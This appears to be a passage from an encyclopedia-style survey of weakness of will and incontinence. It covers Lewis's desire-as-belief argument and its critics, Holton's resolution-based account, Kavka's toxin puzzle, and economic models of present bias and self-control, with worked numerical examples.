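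Requiring only that desire *roughly* match belief does not help, because the gap can be large. If both probabilities start at 0.1, the same news raises Sam's belief that the job would be good to about 0.53 but leaves the job's desirability at 0.1.

None of this shows that anyone acts incontinently. Lewis's argument is about how a perfectly rational agent's desires relate to its beliefs, not how it acts. Sam could satisfy Jeffrey's theory, violate the desire-as-belief thesis, and still never act against his judgment. The argument doesn't refute P2 either. The thesis is about how *confident* Sam is that something is good, while P2 is about which of two things he judges *better*. He might be certain that a postcard from his sister would be good and less sure about a visit, but still judge the visit better and want it more. Even if the thesis were true, it would not rule out people like Sam.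 As *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) points out, if it were a claim about ordinary psychology, everyday incontinence would be enough to refute it.

### Does learning that something is true change how desirable it is?

Bradley and Stefánsson think that Lewis's proof fails at step 3. If desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, learning that A is true should change A's desirability, because people don't get excited about news they already have. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition that is certain to be true, like "it will rain or it won't", has a fixed, neutral desirability, so A's desirability must move towards that value as A becomes more probable. Invariance is therefore inconsistent with the theory Lewis was using, at least in its standard form. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that several prominent philosophers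 have nevertheless accepted it.

This seems right about news, but it does not make the simple thesis attractive. Suppose Sam learns that his sister has got the job, and the desirability of her having it falls to neutral. By the thesis, his confidence that it is good for her to have it must fall too, which is absurd if he has learned only that she has it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply to a similar worry that only the numbers change, and that one outcome can still be better than another, however objective the standard. That explains why desirability can change without causing a problem, but it is less clear that a degree of belief can do the same. Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that the meaning of "A is good" must change.

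They reject the simple thesis in any case, because of a counterexample that does not depend on Invariance. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and just as certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. But if desirability equals degree of belief, our degree of belief that it would be good to save both would have to be close to 2, and no probability exceeds 1. With six friends in the water, our degree of belief that it would be good to save any particular one could be at most about 1/6. The example suggests that, whatever we think of Lewis's proof, the simple thesis was the wrong way to connect desire with judgment because it leaves out *how* good things are.

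Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, raises a different doubt. Lewis assumes that a rational agent could learn any proposition in the standard way, including "A, or A is good". But it is not obvious that people can learn such a proposition and leave the rest of their views about what is good unchanged. If some such updates are not coherent ways of learning, a rational agent need not satisfy the thesis after them. Defenders of the thesis would still have to say which updates to exclude, and give a reason other than that those updates break the thesis.

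Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, propose measuring desire with causal decision theory instead of Jeffrey's formula, which treats an action as evidence. People who spend a Tuesday in bed are often ill, so the news that you will spend Tuesday in bed is bad, even though staying in bed does not make people ill. Causal decision theory evaluates staying in bed by what *would* happen if you did, and its weights can change when you learn that you will stay there, in which case Step 3 fails. But Williams shows that a version of Lewis's argument still works for agents who are certain how the world depends on what they do, because for them the two theories use the same weights. The Ann and Bob example also counts against the causal version of the simple thesis. Lewis used causal decision theory for what people should choose and Jeffrey's theory for what they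 find desirable, since people can desire things they cannot bring about.

### Goodness that depends on the agent

Lewis's proof treats "A is good" as a proposition that stays the same while Sam's beliefs change. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe that some ethical theories deny this. On a simple subjectivist theory, "it would be good for her to get the job" means "I approve of her getting it". What makes the sentence true then depends on the speaker's state of mind, much as with "I am hungry", where it depends on who is speaking and when. When the friend's news changes Sam's state of mind, the sentence may come to express a different proposition. The 2/3 is the probability of the old proposition, and the new one may still have a probability of 1/2.

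Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it "too easy". If we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right probability, but it need not be about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories give the changing proposition real content. For example, many philosophers think the right action is the one with the best results *by the agent's own expectations*, and what is right for Sam in this sense changes with his beliefs.

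A familiar objection to subjectivism is that it makes disagreement disappear, because if Sam approves of the job and his mother does not, both can be telling the truth. Hájek and Pettit think Sam and his mother can still have something to argue about, provided each assumes that people with similar minds should end up approving of the same things. Subjectivism faces another problem when Sam says that it would be best to abstain but wants the wine more. If approving of something is the same as wanting it, what he says is false. If approving is different from wanting, subjectivism doesn't guarantee that the two will match, and P2 needs a separate defense.

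Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance but still argues that Lewis's proof is unsound. The argument starts from the trivial truth that it would be good for something good to happen. From this and the desire-as-belief thesis, Campbell derives that Sam's degree of belief that the job would be good must equal his degree of belief that something good happens, *given* that his sister gets the job. Sam's belief that the job would be good is therefore a conditional belief. It already assumes that she gets the job, so learning that she does cannot change it. The independence that Lewis said could not last then holds automatically. The table above would then misrepresent Sam, because it treats "it would be good" as a separate fact that could be true or false whether or not she gets the job.

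However, Lewis argued in other work that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability. If he was right, Campbell has only found a different reason to reject the thesis. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument, and that those earlier results are controversial. Campbell's derivation needs claims about whether it is good that something good happens, which Bradley and Stefánsson think a defender of the thesis can do without. They also reject Invariance, which Campbell keeps, so the two criticisms of Lewis do not support each other.

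### Desire as expected goodness

In *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991), John Broome proposed a thesis that avoids most of these problems. He lets goodness come in degrees, and equates the desirability of A with how good we should expect the world to be if A is true:

V(A) = the sum, over every degree i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

Suppose that, given Ann's rescue, the world will be good to degree 10 with probability 0.7 and to degree 4 with probability 0.3. The desirability of her rescue is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Rescuing both friends can be much more desirable than rescuing one, because degrees of goodness have no upper limit of 1. Since every probability in the formula is conditional on A, news that rules out only possibilities in which A is false leaves both sides unchanged. If we rewrite the job example with "the world is good" in place of "it would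 be good", Sam's expectation given that his sister gets the job is 1/2 both before and after his friend's news.

Broome argues that both sides in Lewis's dispute can accept that people should desire things in proportion to the good they expect from them, while disagreeing about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good. Those who reject P2 as a claim about psychology can also consistently accept this version of it as a norm. If Sam expects more good from abstaining than from drinking, then rationally he should want to abstain more, but he might not.

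Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson also find a conflict. When an agent learns A, the left-hand side of Broome's equation usually changes in Jeffrey's theory, but the right-hand side does not. They resolve this by letting the degrees of goodness depend on the agent's valuations, so that a world is good to degree i exactly when the agent currently values it to degree i. When Sam learns something and his valuations shift, worlds move between degrees and the two sides stay equal.

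With that change, the equation follows from Jeffrey's formula and holds for anyone who has desirabilities. It is consistent, but we can no longer use it to tell whether Sam's wants differ from his judgment. If his valuations record how strongly he wants things, the worlds in which he drinks count as better tonight because he wants the wine, so drinking has the higher expected goodness. To say that he wants the wine more than he should, we need degrees of goodness that come from his judgment and don't change when the bottle is open.

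## The view that weakness of will is a broken resolution

Most of the philosophers discussed so far use "weakness of will" as another name for incontinence. In 1999 Richard Holton argued that this was a mistake. He thought that when people call someone weak-willed, they usually mean that the person has failed to stick to a plan, which someone can do without acting against their judgment at the time.

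The plans Holton has in mind are resolutions. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) gives the example of someone who judges that it would be best to work this evening, and now most wants to, but expects to want something else more when evening comes. He decides in advance to work, partly so that the decision will hold against those later desires. If he drops the resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat, he may be weak-willed, whereas someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals more is merely fickle.

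Holton says "may be" because some resolutions are not worth keeping. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

### Incontinence with and without a broken resolution

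Holton describes a man who is convinced that every argument favors giving up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to and never will. The man is incontinent whenever he eats a steak. Holton finds this odd, and even culpable, but does not think we would ordinarily call it weakness of will, because the man has no resolution to break.

Conversely, a person can break a resolution without acting incontinently, as in a case from *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao 2017). Suppose you have resolved not to have a second helping of ice cream, but your attention keeps returning to the freezer. You remember that you skipped a helping last week, and conclude that you deserve this one and that it would be best to reward yourself. By the time you eat it, you are doing what you judge best, even though you had resolved not to.

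*What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton 2010) reports an experiment that used a story about a man called Newman. His doctor has warned him that he is likely to die of a heart attack unless he loses weight, so he judges it best to diet and plans to do so. Two weeks later a colleague brings in donuts, and Newman eats one of each of his favorites. If he still thinks, as he eats, that it would be better not to, he is both breaking his resolution and acting incontinently.

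Bratman doesn't say that Sam made a resolution, so on Holton's definition Sam is weak-willed only if we add one, such as a decision before dinner to stop after two glasses. Rosemary, who backed out of an abortion that she thought wrong, is a harder case for the traditional view. Cohen and Handfield argue that acting rationally requires the capacity to keep to a decision, as well as the capacities to judge well and to decide accordingly. Rosemary decided against her judgment and then failed to keep to that decision, so she ended up acting in line with her judgment.

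Holton's claim about ordinary usage was too simple. Alfred Mele asked students whether weakness of will was better described as doing something you believed you shouldn't do or something you had decided not to do. May and Holton report that 49% chose the first description, 33% the second, and the rest neither. Mele also described Joe, who thinks it best to quit smoking at New Year but never decides to. Asked whether Joe displayed some weakness of will, 80% agreed, but only 58% disagreed when asked whether he did *not* display any, so the wording mattered. May and Holton concluded from their own experiments that the ordinary idea has no strict definition. People are readier to call someone weak-willed if the person acts against a judgment or breaks a resolution, but neither is enough alone, and the morality of the action also affects their answers.

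Tenenbaum doubts that breaking a resolution is irrational in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, although they would do him no harm. When someone serves him one, he reconsiders, decides that he should enjoy himself more, and eats it. Holton can agree that this man revises his resolution reasonably and so is not weak-willed. But Tenenbaum thinks that when such a revision is irrational, the traditional view, on which weak-willed people act against their own best judgment, can explain why. The person has judged that he should not rely on his reasoning when he is tempted, and then relies on it anyway.

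That explanation fits a recovering drinker who has learned to distrust himself at parties. It is less convincing for the ice-cream eater, who may never have considered how well she reasons when ice cream is within reach. Her mistake seems to be accepting a bad argument because she wants its conclusion.

Yao questions whether weakness of will has to be unreasonable. Yao compares strength of will to diligence and efficiency, which people can use for bad ends. Someone in a foul mood might work out the worst thing to do and then do it with great determination. Yao would call this person both incontinent and strong-willed.

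### Giving in with a clear head

Suppose Newman and the ice-cream eater both had good reasons for their resolutions. Newman eats while thinking he shouldn't, and she eats because she has persuaded herself she should. If incontinence is always irrational and a change of mind is not, Newman could have avoided the charge of irrationality by persuading himself that he deserved the donuts.

Alison McIntyre argued in 2006 that this can't be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks everyone who is weak-willed in Holton's sense has the same defect, which is that they tried and failed to manage their future conduct. She doesn't think this makes them all irrational, since keeping a foolish resolution can be worse than breaking it. She also holds that people who give in without revising their judgment are usually more rational than those who rationalize. In her view, staying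 clear-headed about one's reasons under strong temptation can be "a modest accomplishment".

What happens next gives her view some support. Newman still knows that the donuts are bad for him, and can use this knowledge to avoid the office kitchen tomorrow. The ice-cream eater has a new, poorly supported belief that may lead her to a third helping. However, the argument does not apply to everyone who changes their mind under temptation. Tenenbaum's dieter gives in because he has reasoned well, and he would gain nothing by keeping his earlier judgment.

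### What authority does an earlier plan have?

The standard view in decision theory is that people should choose according to their current preferences. If the ice-cream eater now prefers a second helping, her resolution gives her a reason to refuse it only if breaking the resolution would have effects she now cares about, such as making her less confident that she will keep her next resolution.

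Michael Bratman's theory of planning, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), gives earlier decisions a larger role. He argues that intentions are a distinct kind of mental state, not a combination of beliefs and desires. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday treats the matter as settled, so she stops deliberating about whether to go, works out how to get to the airport, and lets others rely on her coming. People have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they do better if they don't reopen such questions without a good reason.

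But Bratman denies that intending to do something is itself a reason to do it. If it were, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by intending it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Resolutions seem to allow this. Holton imagines a young, fit smoker who has good reason to quit soon, although today's cigarette will do her no noticeable harm. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette if she has resolved to quit next week, but smoking it seems unreasonable if she has resolved to quit today, even though the two cases differ only in her resolution.

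Holton responds by distinguishing between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. He thinks a resolution gives the smoker a strong reason not to reconsider in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. If she reconsiders anyway, her resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may rightly decide to smoke. He compares her to people ruled by a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for them to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division.

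In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) concludes that it is irrational to keep a resolution after reconsidering it and judging that one should give it up. But someone who does not reconsider can keep the resolution without being irrational, even if they would have given it up after reconsidering.

This advice is useful only if people can keep a resolution in mind without reconsidering it. Holton cites experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one cookie whenever they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting. Those who succeeded sometimes quietly repeated what they were waiting for, but mostly they distracted themselves, for example by singing or covering their eyes. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. The results fit equally well with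 Mele's view that a reward in front of us attracts us more strongly, whether or not we reconsider. Holton also relied on experiments in which using self-control seemed to leave people with less of it afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers have increasingly questioned this effect.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in which people benefit from having a plan but not from carrying it out. A millionaire offers you money if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you intend to drink it, and if you do, the millionaire will pay you in the morning. You can keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin.

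Suppose that the prize is $100,000 and that you would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. You could end up with any of four results:

| | You drink | You do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| You had the intention at midnight | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| You did not have it | −$1,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, you either have the money or you don't. Either way, you are $1,000 better off if you don't drink the toxin, so you won't drink it if you choose by the preferences you have then. But you can predict this tonight, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you are sure you won't do. You therefore get nothing, while someone who could be relied on to carry out the plan would get $99,000.

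Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* (1990) is meant for agents who want to avoid such losses. Resolute agents adopt the plan that seems best at the start and follow it, even if it no longer seems best when the time comes to act. They cannot get the best result in the table, $100,000, because they cannot sincerely plan to drink while also planning not to. They can plan to drink and then do it, which leaves them with $99,000.

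David Gauthier limited this in 1994, proposing that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than never having made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since the agent ends up with $99,000 rather than nothing. The test rules out carrying out a threat that has failed. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to close his shop if the landlord raises the rent, and the landlord raises it anyway. Even if the threat was a sensible gamble, closing the shop would now leave the shopkeeper worse off than if he had said nothing, so Gauthier would release him from his plan.

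Both theories can require people to act against their judgment. Imagine you have the money and are holding the glass. You see no further benefit in drinking, and judge that it would be better, all things considered, not to. If you drink anyway, you satisfy Davidson's definition of incontinence, even though you act from firmness rather than temptation. Resolute agents avoid incontinence here only if the resolution also changes what they judge best, or if they don't form a new judgment when the time comes.

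Bratman thinks it would be irrational to drink the toxin. He suggests that people deciding whether to keep to a plan should consider how they will feel about it once it is over. Someone who refuses a third glass of wine tonight will be glad of it tomorrow and would have regretted giving in, whereas someone who leaves the toxin alone will have nothing to regret. This gives plans authority against temptation without requiring anyone to make themselves ill for no benefit. But it is not obvious why tomorrow's attitude should matter more than tonight's. Holton answers that regret can be a sign that a choice was mistaken, though it does not make the choice mistaken.

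Holton also agrees that anyone who reconsiders should not drink. He is less sure whether they should reconsider. The resolution has already served its purpose, which is a reason to reconsider it, but it was meant to withstand the wish to avoid being ill. He thinks that if such offers were common, parents would teach their children not to reconsider these resolutions, much as we teach children not to reconsider whether to keep a promise.

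Holton thinks that you can sometimes rationally form an intention that you know you would drop on reflection. His example is a ship's commander who knows that an attacker is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The commander could wait, calculate the exact position and use a single missile. But other attacks are coming, so the commander plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc and turns to other matters. The plan is sensible even though the commander would change it after working out the position, because there is good reason not to spend time on that. In the toxin case, by contrast, nothing else needs your attention, and you can see without calculation that drinking is pointless.

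### Resolutions as reasons

In *Resolutions provide reasons*, Bales and Handfield (2021) argue, against Bratman and Holton, that resolving to do something gives a person a reason to do it. Their example is the Cookie Monster, who resolves to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday he sees some, and his desire for them leads him to believe, wrongly, that he can stop after one. Given what he now wants and believes, it seems he ought to eat. But he made the resolution for precisely this situation, and keeping it seems rational. Bales and Handfield conclude that his resolution gives him a reason not to eat the cookies.

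Bales and Handfield argue mainly from the success of people who treat their resolutions as reasons. These people tend to do better by their own standards, and when people succeed because of how they act, that is some evidence that they are acting rationally. Rational people are moved by considerations that really are reasons, so this success is also some evidence that resolutions are reasons. Bales and Handfield avoid an older argument, which relied on Gauthier's idea that the rules of rationality are those it would be rational to choose. That argument is circular, because we need some rules of rationality before we can say which choice of rules would be rational.

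They answer the bootstrapping objection by restricting the claim to resolutions that people both rationally form and rationally retain. Resolving to stab yourself gives you no reason to do it, because you could not rationally have made the resolution. If you resolve to take one of two equally good jobs and the other then offers higher pay, you should drop the resolution. They treat the toxin the same way. Even if you could rationally resolve to drink it, the resolution has no further use once the scan is over, so you should abandon it, and you then have no reason to drink.

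The account depends heavily on this restriction. But whether the Cookie Monster should retain his resolution on Monday is very close to the original question of what authority it has over him. Bales and Handfield offer no general test and rely on cases where they think the answer is clear. They can distinguish the Cookie Monster from the toxin drinker because the Cookie Monster's resolution still serves its purpose, but harder cases remain open.

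They also have to explain why a resolution does not feel like one more item on a list of pros and cons. The Cookie Monster is not supposed to weigh his resolution against how delicious the cookies are. Bales and Handfield borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a *second-order reason*, a reason to give other reasons more or less weight, or to ignore them. For example, if a friend agrees to take part in a mildly painful prank, her consent may be a reason to disregard the pain. The resolution likewise reduces the weight of the cookies' taste enough that, on balance, his reasons favor abstaining.

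If the Cookie Monster recognizes this, he will judge it best to abstain, and he can keep his resolution without acting against his judgment. But his desire has distorted his beliefs, and it may also stop him from seeing that the resolution matters. He might then judge it best to eat but abstain anyway, out of habit or stubbornness. By Davidson's definition he would be acting incontinently, although on Bales and Handfield's view he would be doing what his reasons support.

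### Resisting temptation without relying on the plan

McClennen and Gauthier recommend keeping to plans because people who do so seem to end up better off by their own standards. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that this does not justify resisting temptation if an agent's standards are simply its preferences among outcomes.

The difficulty is clearest when the same temptation keeps coming back. Suppose that someone is tempted at every coffee break to watch a second episode of a show. At each break, she ranks the possible patterns as follows, from best to worst:

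1. Watch a second episode today and stop after one on all other days.
2. Stop after one every day.
3. Watch a second episode every day.
4. Stop after one today and watch a second on all other days.

Even when she is tempted, she prefers always stopping to never stopping, so a firm policy of stopping looks attractive. But unless today's choice affects what she does on other days, she does better by today's ranking if she watches now. If she will stop on the other days, she prefers watching only today to always stopping, and if she won't, she prefers never stopping to stopping only today. The policy requires her to act against her present preferences, which were supposed to be the standard for judging her choice.

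Thoma proposes that we judge people's choices by their more basic desires instead. The viewer may want both to relax and to finish her work, and these desires may be just as strong during the break as before it. If stopping serves them better, her preference for another episode does not accurately reflect what she wants. She should stop for that reason, and except in one special case she needs no further argument that keeping to a plan is rational. *Resolution and Resolve* also avoids assuming that people's preferences at each moment determine what is most rational for them to do, so it mostly sets aside the question of whether to act on an earlier preference after it has changed.

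If her basic desires have changed as well, and she now cares much less about her work, Thoma's proposal gives her less reason to stop. Thoma argues that the usual requirements of decision theory apply only to people who want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time. That desire would give the viewer some reason to stick to what she decided before the break, and without it she might have none.

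## Economic models of temptation and self-control

Before the coffee break begins, Thoma's viewer prefers to stop after one episode, but once it begins, the viewer prefers to watch another. Economists have modeled reversals like this since the 1950s. Some later models describe a conflict at a single moment, which is closer to Sam's situation, but it is often unclear whether any part of them represents the judgment he acts against.

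### Present bias

In standard economic models, people discount a future reward by a fixed proportion for each day they have to wait. Their preference between two dated rewards therefore never depends on when they compare them. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) showed that people who discount in other ways will want to restrict their own future choices. Psychologists later found that animals discount differently, with a reward losing a lot of its value over the first short delay and less over each later one. George Ainslie and others extended the finding to humans. The psychologists described this pattern with a hyperbola, on which a reward *x* days away has 1/(1 + *kx*) of its immediate value.

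Most economists use a simpler formula. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how much each generation cares about later ones, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used it for conflicts within one person:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is the person's utility in period *t*, and δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay. The number β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything not immediate. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting and call people with β below 1 *present-biased*. If β is 1, the formula is the standard one.

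Suppose a student can either watch a film tonight, worth 6 to her when she watches it, or finish some work, worth 9 to her tomorrow. Her β is 0.6, and she doesn't otherwise discount the future, so δ is 1.

| | Film tonight | Finished work tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her yesterday | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| Value to her tonight | 6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |

Yesterday both rewards were in the future, so β reduced both and she preferred to work. Tonight β reduces only the value of the work, so she prefers the film. Ordinary impatience would not reverse her preference in this way. If β were 1 and she discounted everything by 40% a day, she would value the film at 6 and the work at 5.4 tonight. Yesterday she would have valued them at 3.6 and 3.24, so she would have preferred the film then too.

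Ordinary discounting, which uses a constant rate, also turns slight impatience from one day to the next into extreme impatience over a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. At a constant rate, this person would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about a year from now, and nobody is that impatient.

With the psychologists' hyperbola, the student's preference would change gradually. If *k* is 1, then two days ahead she prefers to work, one day ahead she is indifferent, and on the night itself she prefers the film. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people are mostly biased towards the present moment itself, as in the simpler formula, but admit that there is little evidence comparing the two formulas directly.

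The formula gives the student only one ranking tonight, so she is not yet incontinent. We could add a second ranking by setting β to 1, which gives 6 for the film and 9 for the work. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this her "long-run utility" and recommend it as a measure of her welfare. If she still judges by these numbers when she starts watching the film, she is acting against her judgment. But β might describe a change in her judgment. Socrates would say that the film looks better to her because it is near, while Mele would say that she wants it more without rating it more highly. She makes the same choices either way, so the formula fits both accounts.

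### Who would pay to be bound?

How the student handles her bias depends on whether she expects it. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes a *naive* person, who believes that her future preferences will match her present ones, from a *sophisticated* person, who knows exactly how they will change. If the student was naive, yesterday she expected to spend tonight working and saw no reason to pay for help. If she was sophisticated, she knew she would watch the film unless something stopped her.

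Yesterday, the sophisticated student would have given up as much as 1.8 units of utility on the spot to make sure she would work. Otherwise she would watch the film, which was worth 3.6 to her then, while finishing the work was worth 5.4. She would have accepted a loss of up to 3 units if it fell tonight or tomorrow, because she would have discounted it to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

A threat could require much less sacrifice. If watching the film meant losing something worth more than 0.6 tonight, she would prefer to work. As long as she could not cancel the penalty, she would never incur it.

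Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. Strotz had his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. Laibson points out that pensions, houses and other assets that are hard to sell quickly can have the same effect, and that they made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. He suggests that easier borrowing could leave people worse off by making it easier to spend this wealth.

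But people may restrict their choices without intending to control themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that assets that are hard to sell often pay higher returns, so naive people have a reason to buy them too. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be rationing herself, or she may wrongly predict each time that she won't want many.

Foresight does not always help. Suppose the student has one cinema ticket, and the film will be worth 6 tonight, 9 tomorrow and 14 the day after. If she is naive, she compares 6 with 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 and decides to wait for the last film, but tomorrow she will compare 9 with 8.4 and use the ticket. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she won't hold out until the last film, so she compares 6 with 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and uses the ticket tonight, on the worst of the three films. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight is more useful when the effort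 comes before the reward, as with writing a paper. A naive person can put off the paper again and again, each time believing that she will write it tomorrow, while a sophisticated person knows how much she will lose by delaying.

People also resist temptation without any outside device. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, argues that a satisfactory model has to explain how they do this while paying full attention to what tempts them. He has long suggested that people treat today's choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose the student will face the same choice between a film and work tomorrow night. Tonight she values the four possible patterns as follows:

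- film tonight, work tomorrow: 6 + 5.4 = 11.4
- work both nights: 5.4 + 5.4 = 10.8
- film both nights: 6 + 3.6 = 9.6
- work tonight, film tomorrow: 5.4 + 3.6 = 9.0

If she believes that tomorrow she will do whatever she does tonight, she compares 10.8 with 9.6 and works. Thoma's viewer ranks her coffee breaks in the same order. Thoma's objection also applies, because this comparison is a good reason to work only if tonight's choice actually affects tomorrow's.

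### Temptation as a cost

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain the demand for commitment without assuming that preferences change. In their model, a person first chooses a *menu*, the set of options she will have later, and then chooses an option from it. She might pick a vegetarian restaurant in the morning because she knows that a hamburger would tempt her at lunch.

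The value of a menu *A* is:

U(A) = max over *x* in *A* of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over *y* in *A* of v(y)

The function *u* ranks the options as the person would if she could commit to one in advance, and *v* measures how tempting each one is. At lunchtime she chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The value of the menu is the *u* of that option minus the difference between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of what she chose. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control, which is zero if she chooses the most tempting option or has only one option.

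Let abstaining have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0 for Sam, and let drinking have *u* = 2. How he behaves depends on how tempting the wine is:

| | Abstaining (u + v) | Drinking (u + v) | What Sam does | Value of having both options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking has v = 2 | 5 | 4 | Abstains | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Drinking has v = 4 | 5 | 6 | Drinks | 6 − 4 = 2 |

An evening without wine is worth 5 to Sam, and an evening on which he has to drink is worth 2. We can therefore learn how he expects to behave from the menus he prefers in the morning:

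- If he expects to resist at a cost, he ranks {abstain} above {abstain, drink}, and {abstain, drink} above {drink}.
- If he expects to give in, he ranks {abstain} above {abstain, drink}, and is indifferent between {abstain, drink} and {drink}.

Someone who feels no temptation values a menu by its best option, so they are indifferent between {abstain} and {abstain, drink}. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker condition, Set Betweenness. If a person likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, then the combined menu is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits their formula if and only if it satisfies this condition and three standard ones.

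Set Betweenness excludes some familiar kinds of temptation. Sam might manage an evening with wine in the house, or one with whisky, but find an evening with both worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations may add up, and leave such cases out to keep their theory close to the standard one.

Their model predicts that a person may give something up to remove an option she would not choose, because resisting it is unpleasant. A sophisticated present-biased person would do so only to remove options that she would otherwise choose. If drinking has *v* = 2, Sam will not drink, but he would still give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the wine out of the house. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people like Sam in a laboratory by tempting subjects with a story during a tedious task.

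The two models also make different predictions about savings. Suppose a present-biased person has some money in an ordinary account and some in a pension. Locking away one more dollar won't make her spend less, because she can spend a dollar from the ordinary account instead. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) compares the models in a simple economy, where present-biased people therefore hold only money they can spend at once or only money they cannot. But most people with pensions or houses also have bank accounts. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own model, holding both makes sense because every dollar out of reach makes spending a little less tempting.

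Gul and Pesendorfer deny that people who give in to temptation are inconsistent. They imagine someone who arranges never to smoke again, is unexpectedly offered a pack of cigarettes, and takes it. This person prefers not to have cigarettes available, but prefers to smoke when they are. These preferences are about different things, so the person can have both all along.

Sam's ranking by *u* does not change between morning and night either. It still puts abstaining at 5 and drinking at 2 when he drinks, so his choice goes against a ranking in the model at the moment he makes it. This is closer to Bratman's story than a reversal over time is. But Gul and Pesendorfer define *u* by what Sam would choose if he could commit himself, and they do not claim that it represents what he thinks best while he is drinking.

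### Planners and doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, thought that earlier economists had discussed commitment but missed the main problem, self-control. They modeled a person as a small organization in which two parts exist at the same time, a farsighted *planner* who cares about the person's whole life and a *doer* who cares only about the present. Their conflict resembles the one between a firm's owners and its managers. Just as owners can offer managers bonuses or limit what they may do, the planner can make overspending feel bad or adopt a rule against borrowing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) cited this model when Richard Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics. It described the problem as people failing to carry out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are.

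Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later developed a related model in which a patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, one for each period. They all agree on how good each period's results are, but each short-run self ignores the future. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so reduces utility.

In the student's case, the short-run self wants the film because it offers 6 tonight, while work offers nothing until tomorrow. Suppose self-control costs the long-run self 0.6 for each unit of pleasure she gives up tonight. Getting her to work costs 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and leaves 9 − 3.6 = 5.4, which is less than 6, so the long-run self lets her watch the film. At a cost of 0.25 per unit, working would leave 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, which is more than 6, so she would work. Fudenberg and Levine also allow the cost to rise more steeply as people exert more self-control,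 so refusing wine can be harder for someone who is also refusing cake.

In these models, the planner or long-run self holds the considered judgment, and the conflict occurs at one moment. Yet neither of the student's selves is incontinent when she watches the film. The short-run self has no view about tomorrow to act against, and the long-run self has concluded that stopping the short-run self isn't worth the effort. Watson drew a similar conclusion about anyone who thinks resisting is not worth the effort.

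In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia describe a planner who tries to stop the doer and can fail. They use Gul and Pesendorfer's numbers but interpret them as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose drinking has *v* = 2. The doer cares only about *v*, so it gains 2 if Sam drinks. The planner cares about *u* + *v*, so it gains 5 − 4 = 1 if he abstains. In equilibrium, each side's effort is proportional to what it can gain, so the doer wins two times in three.

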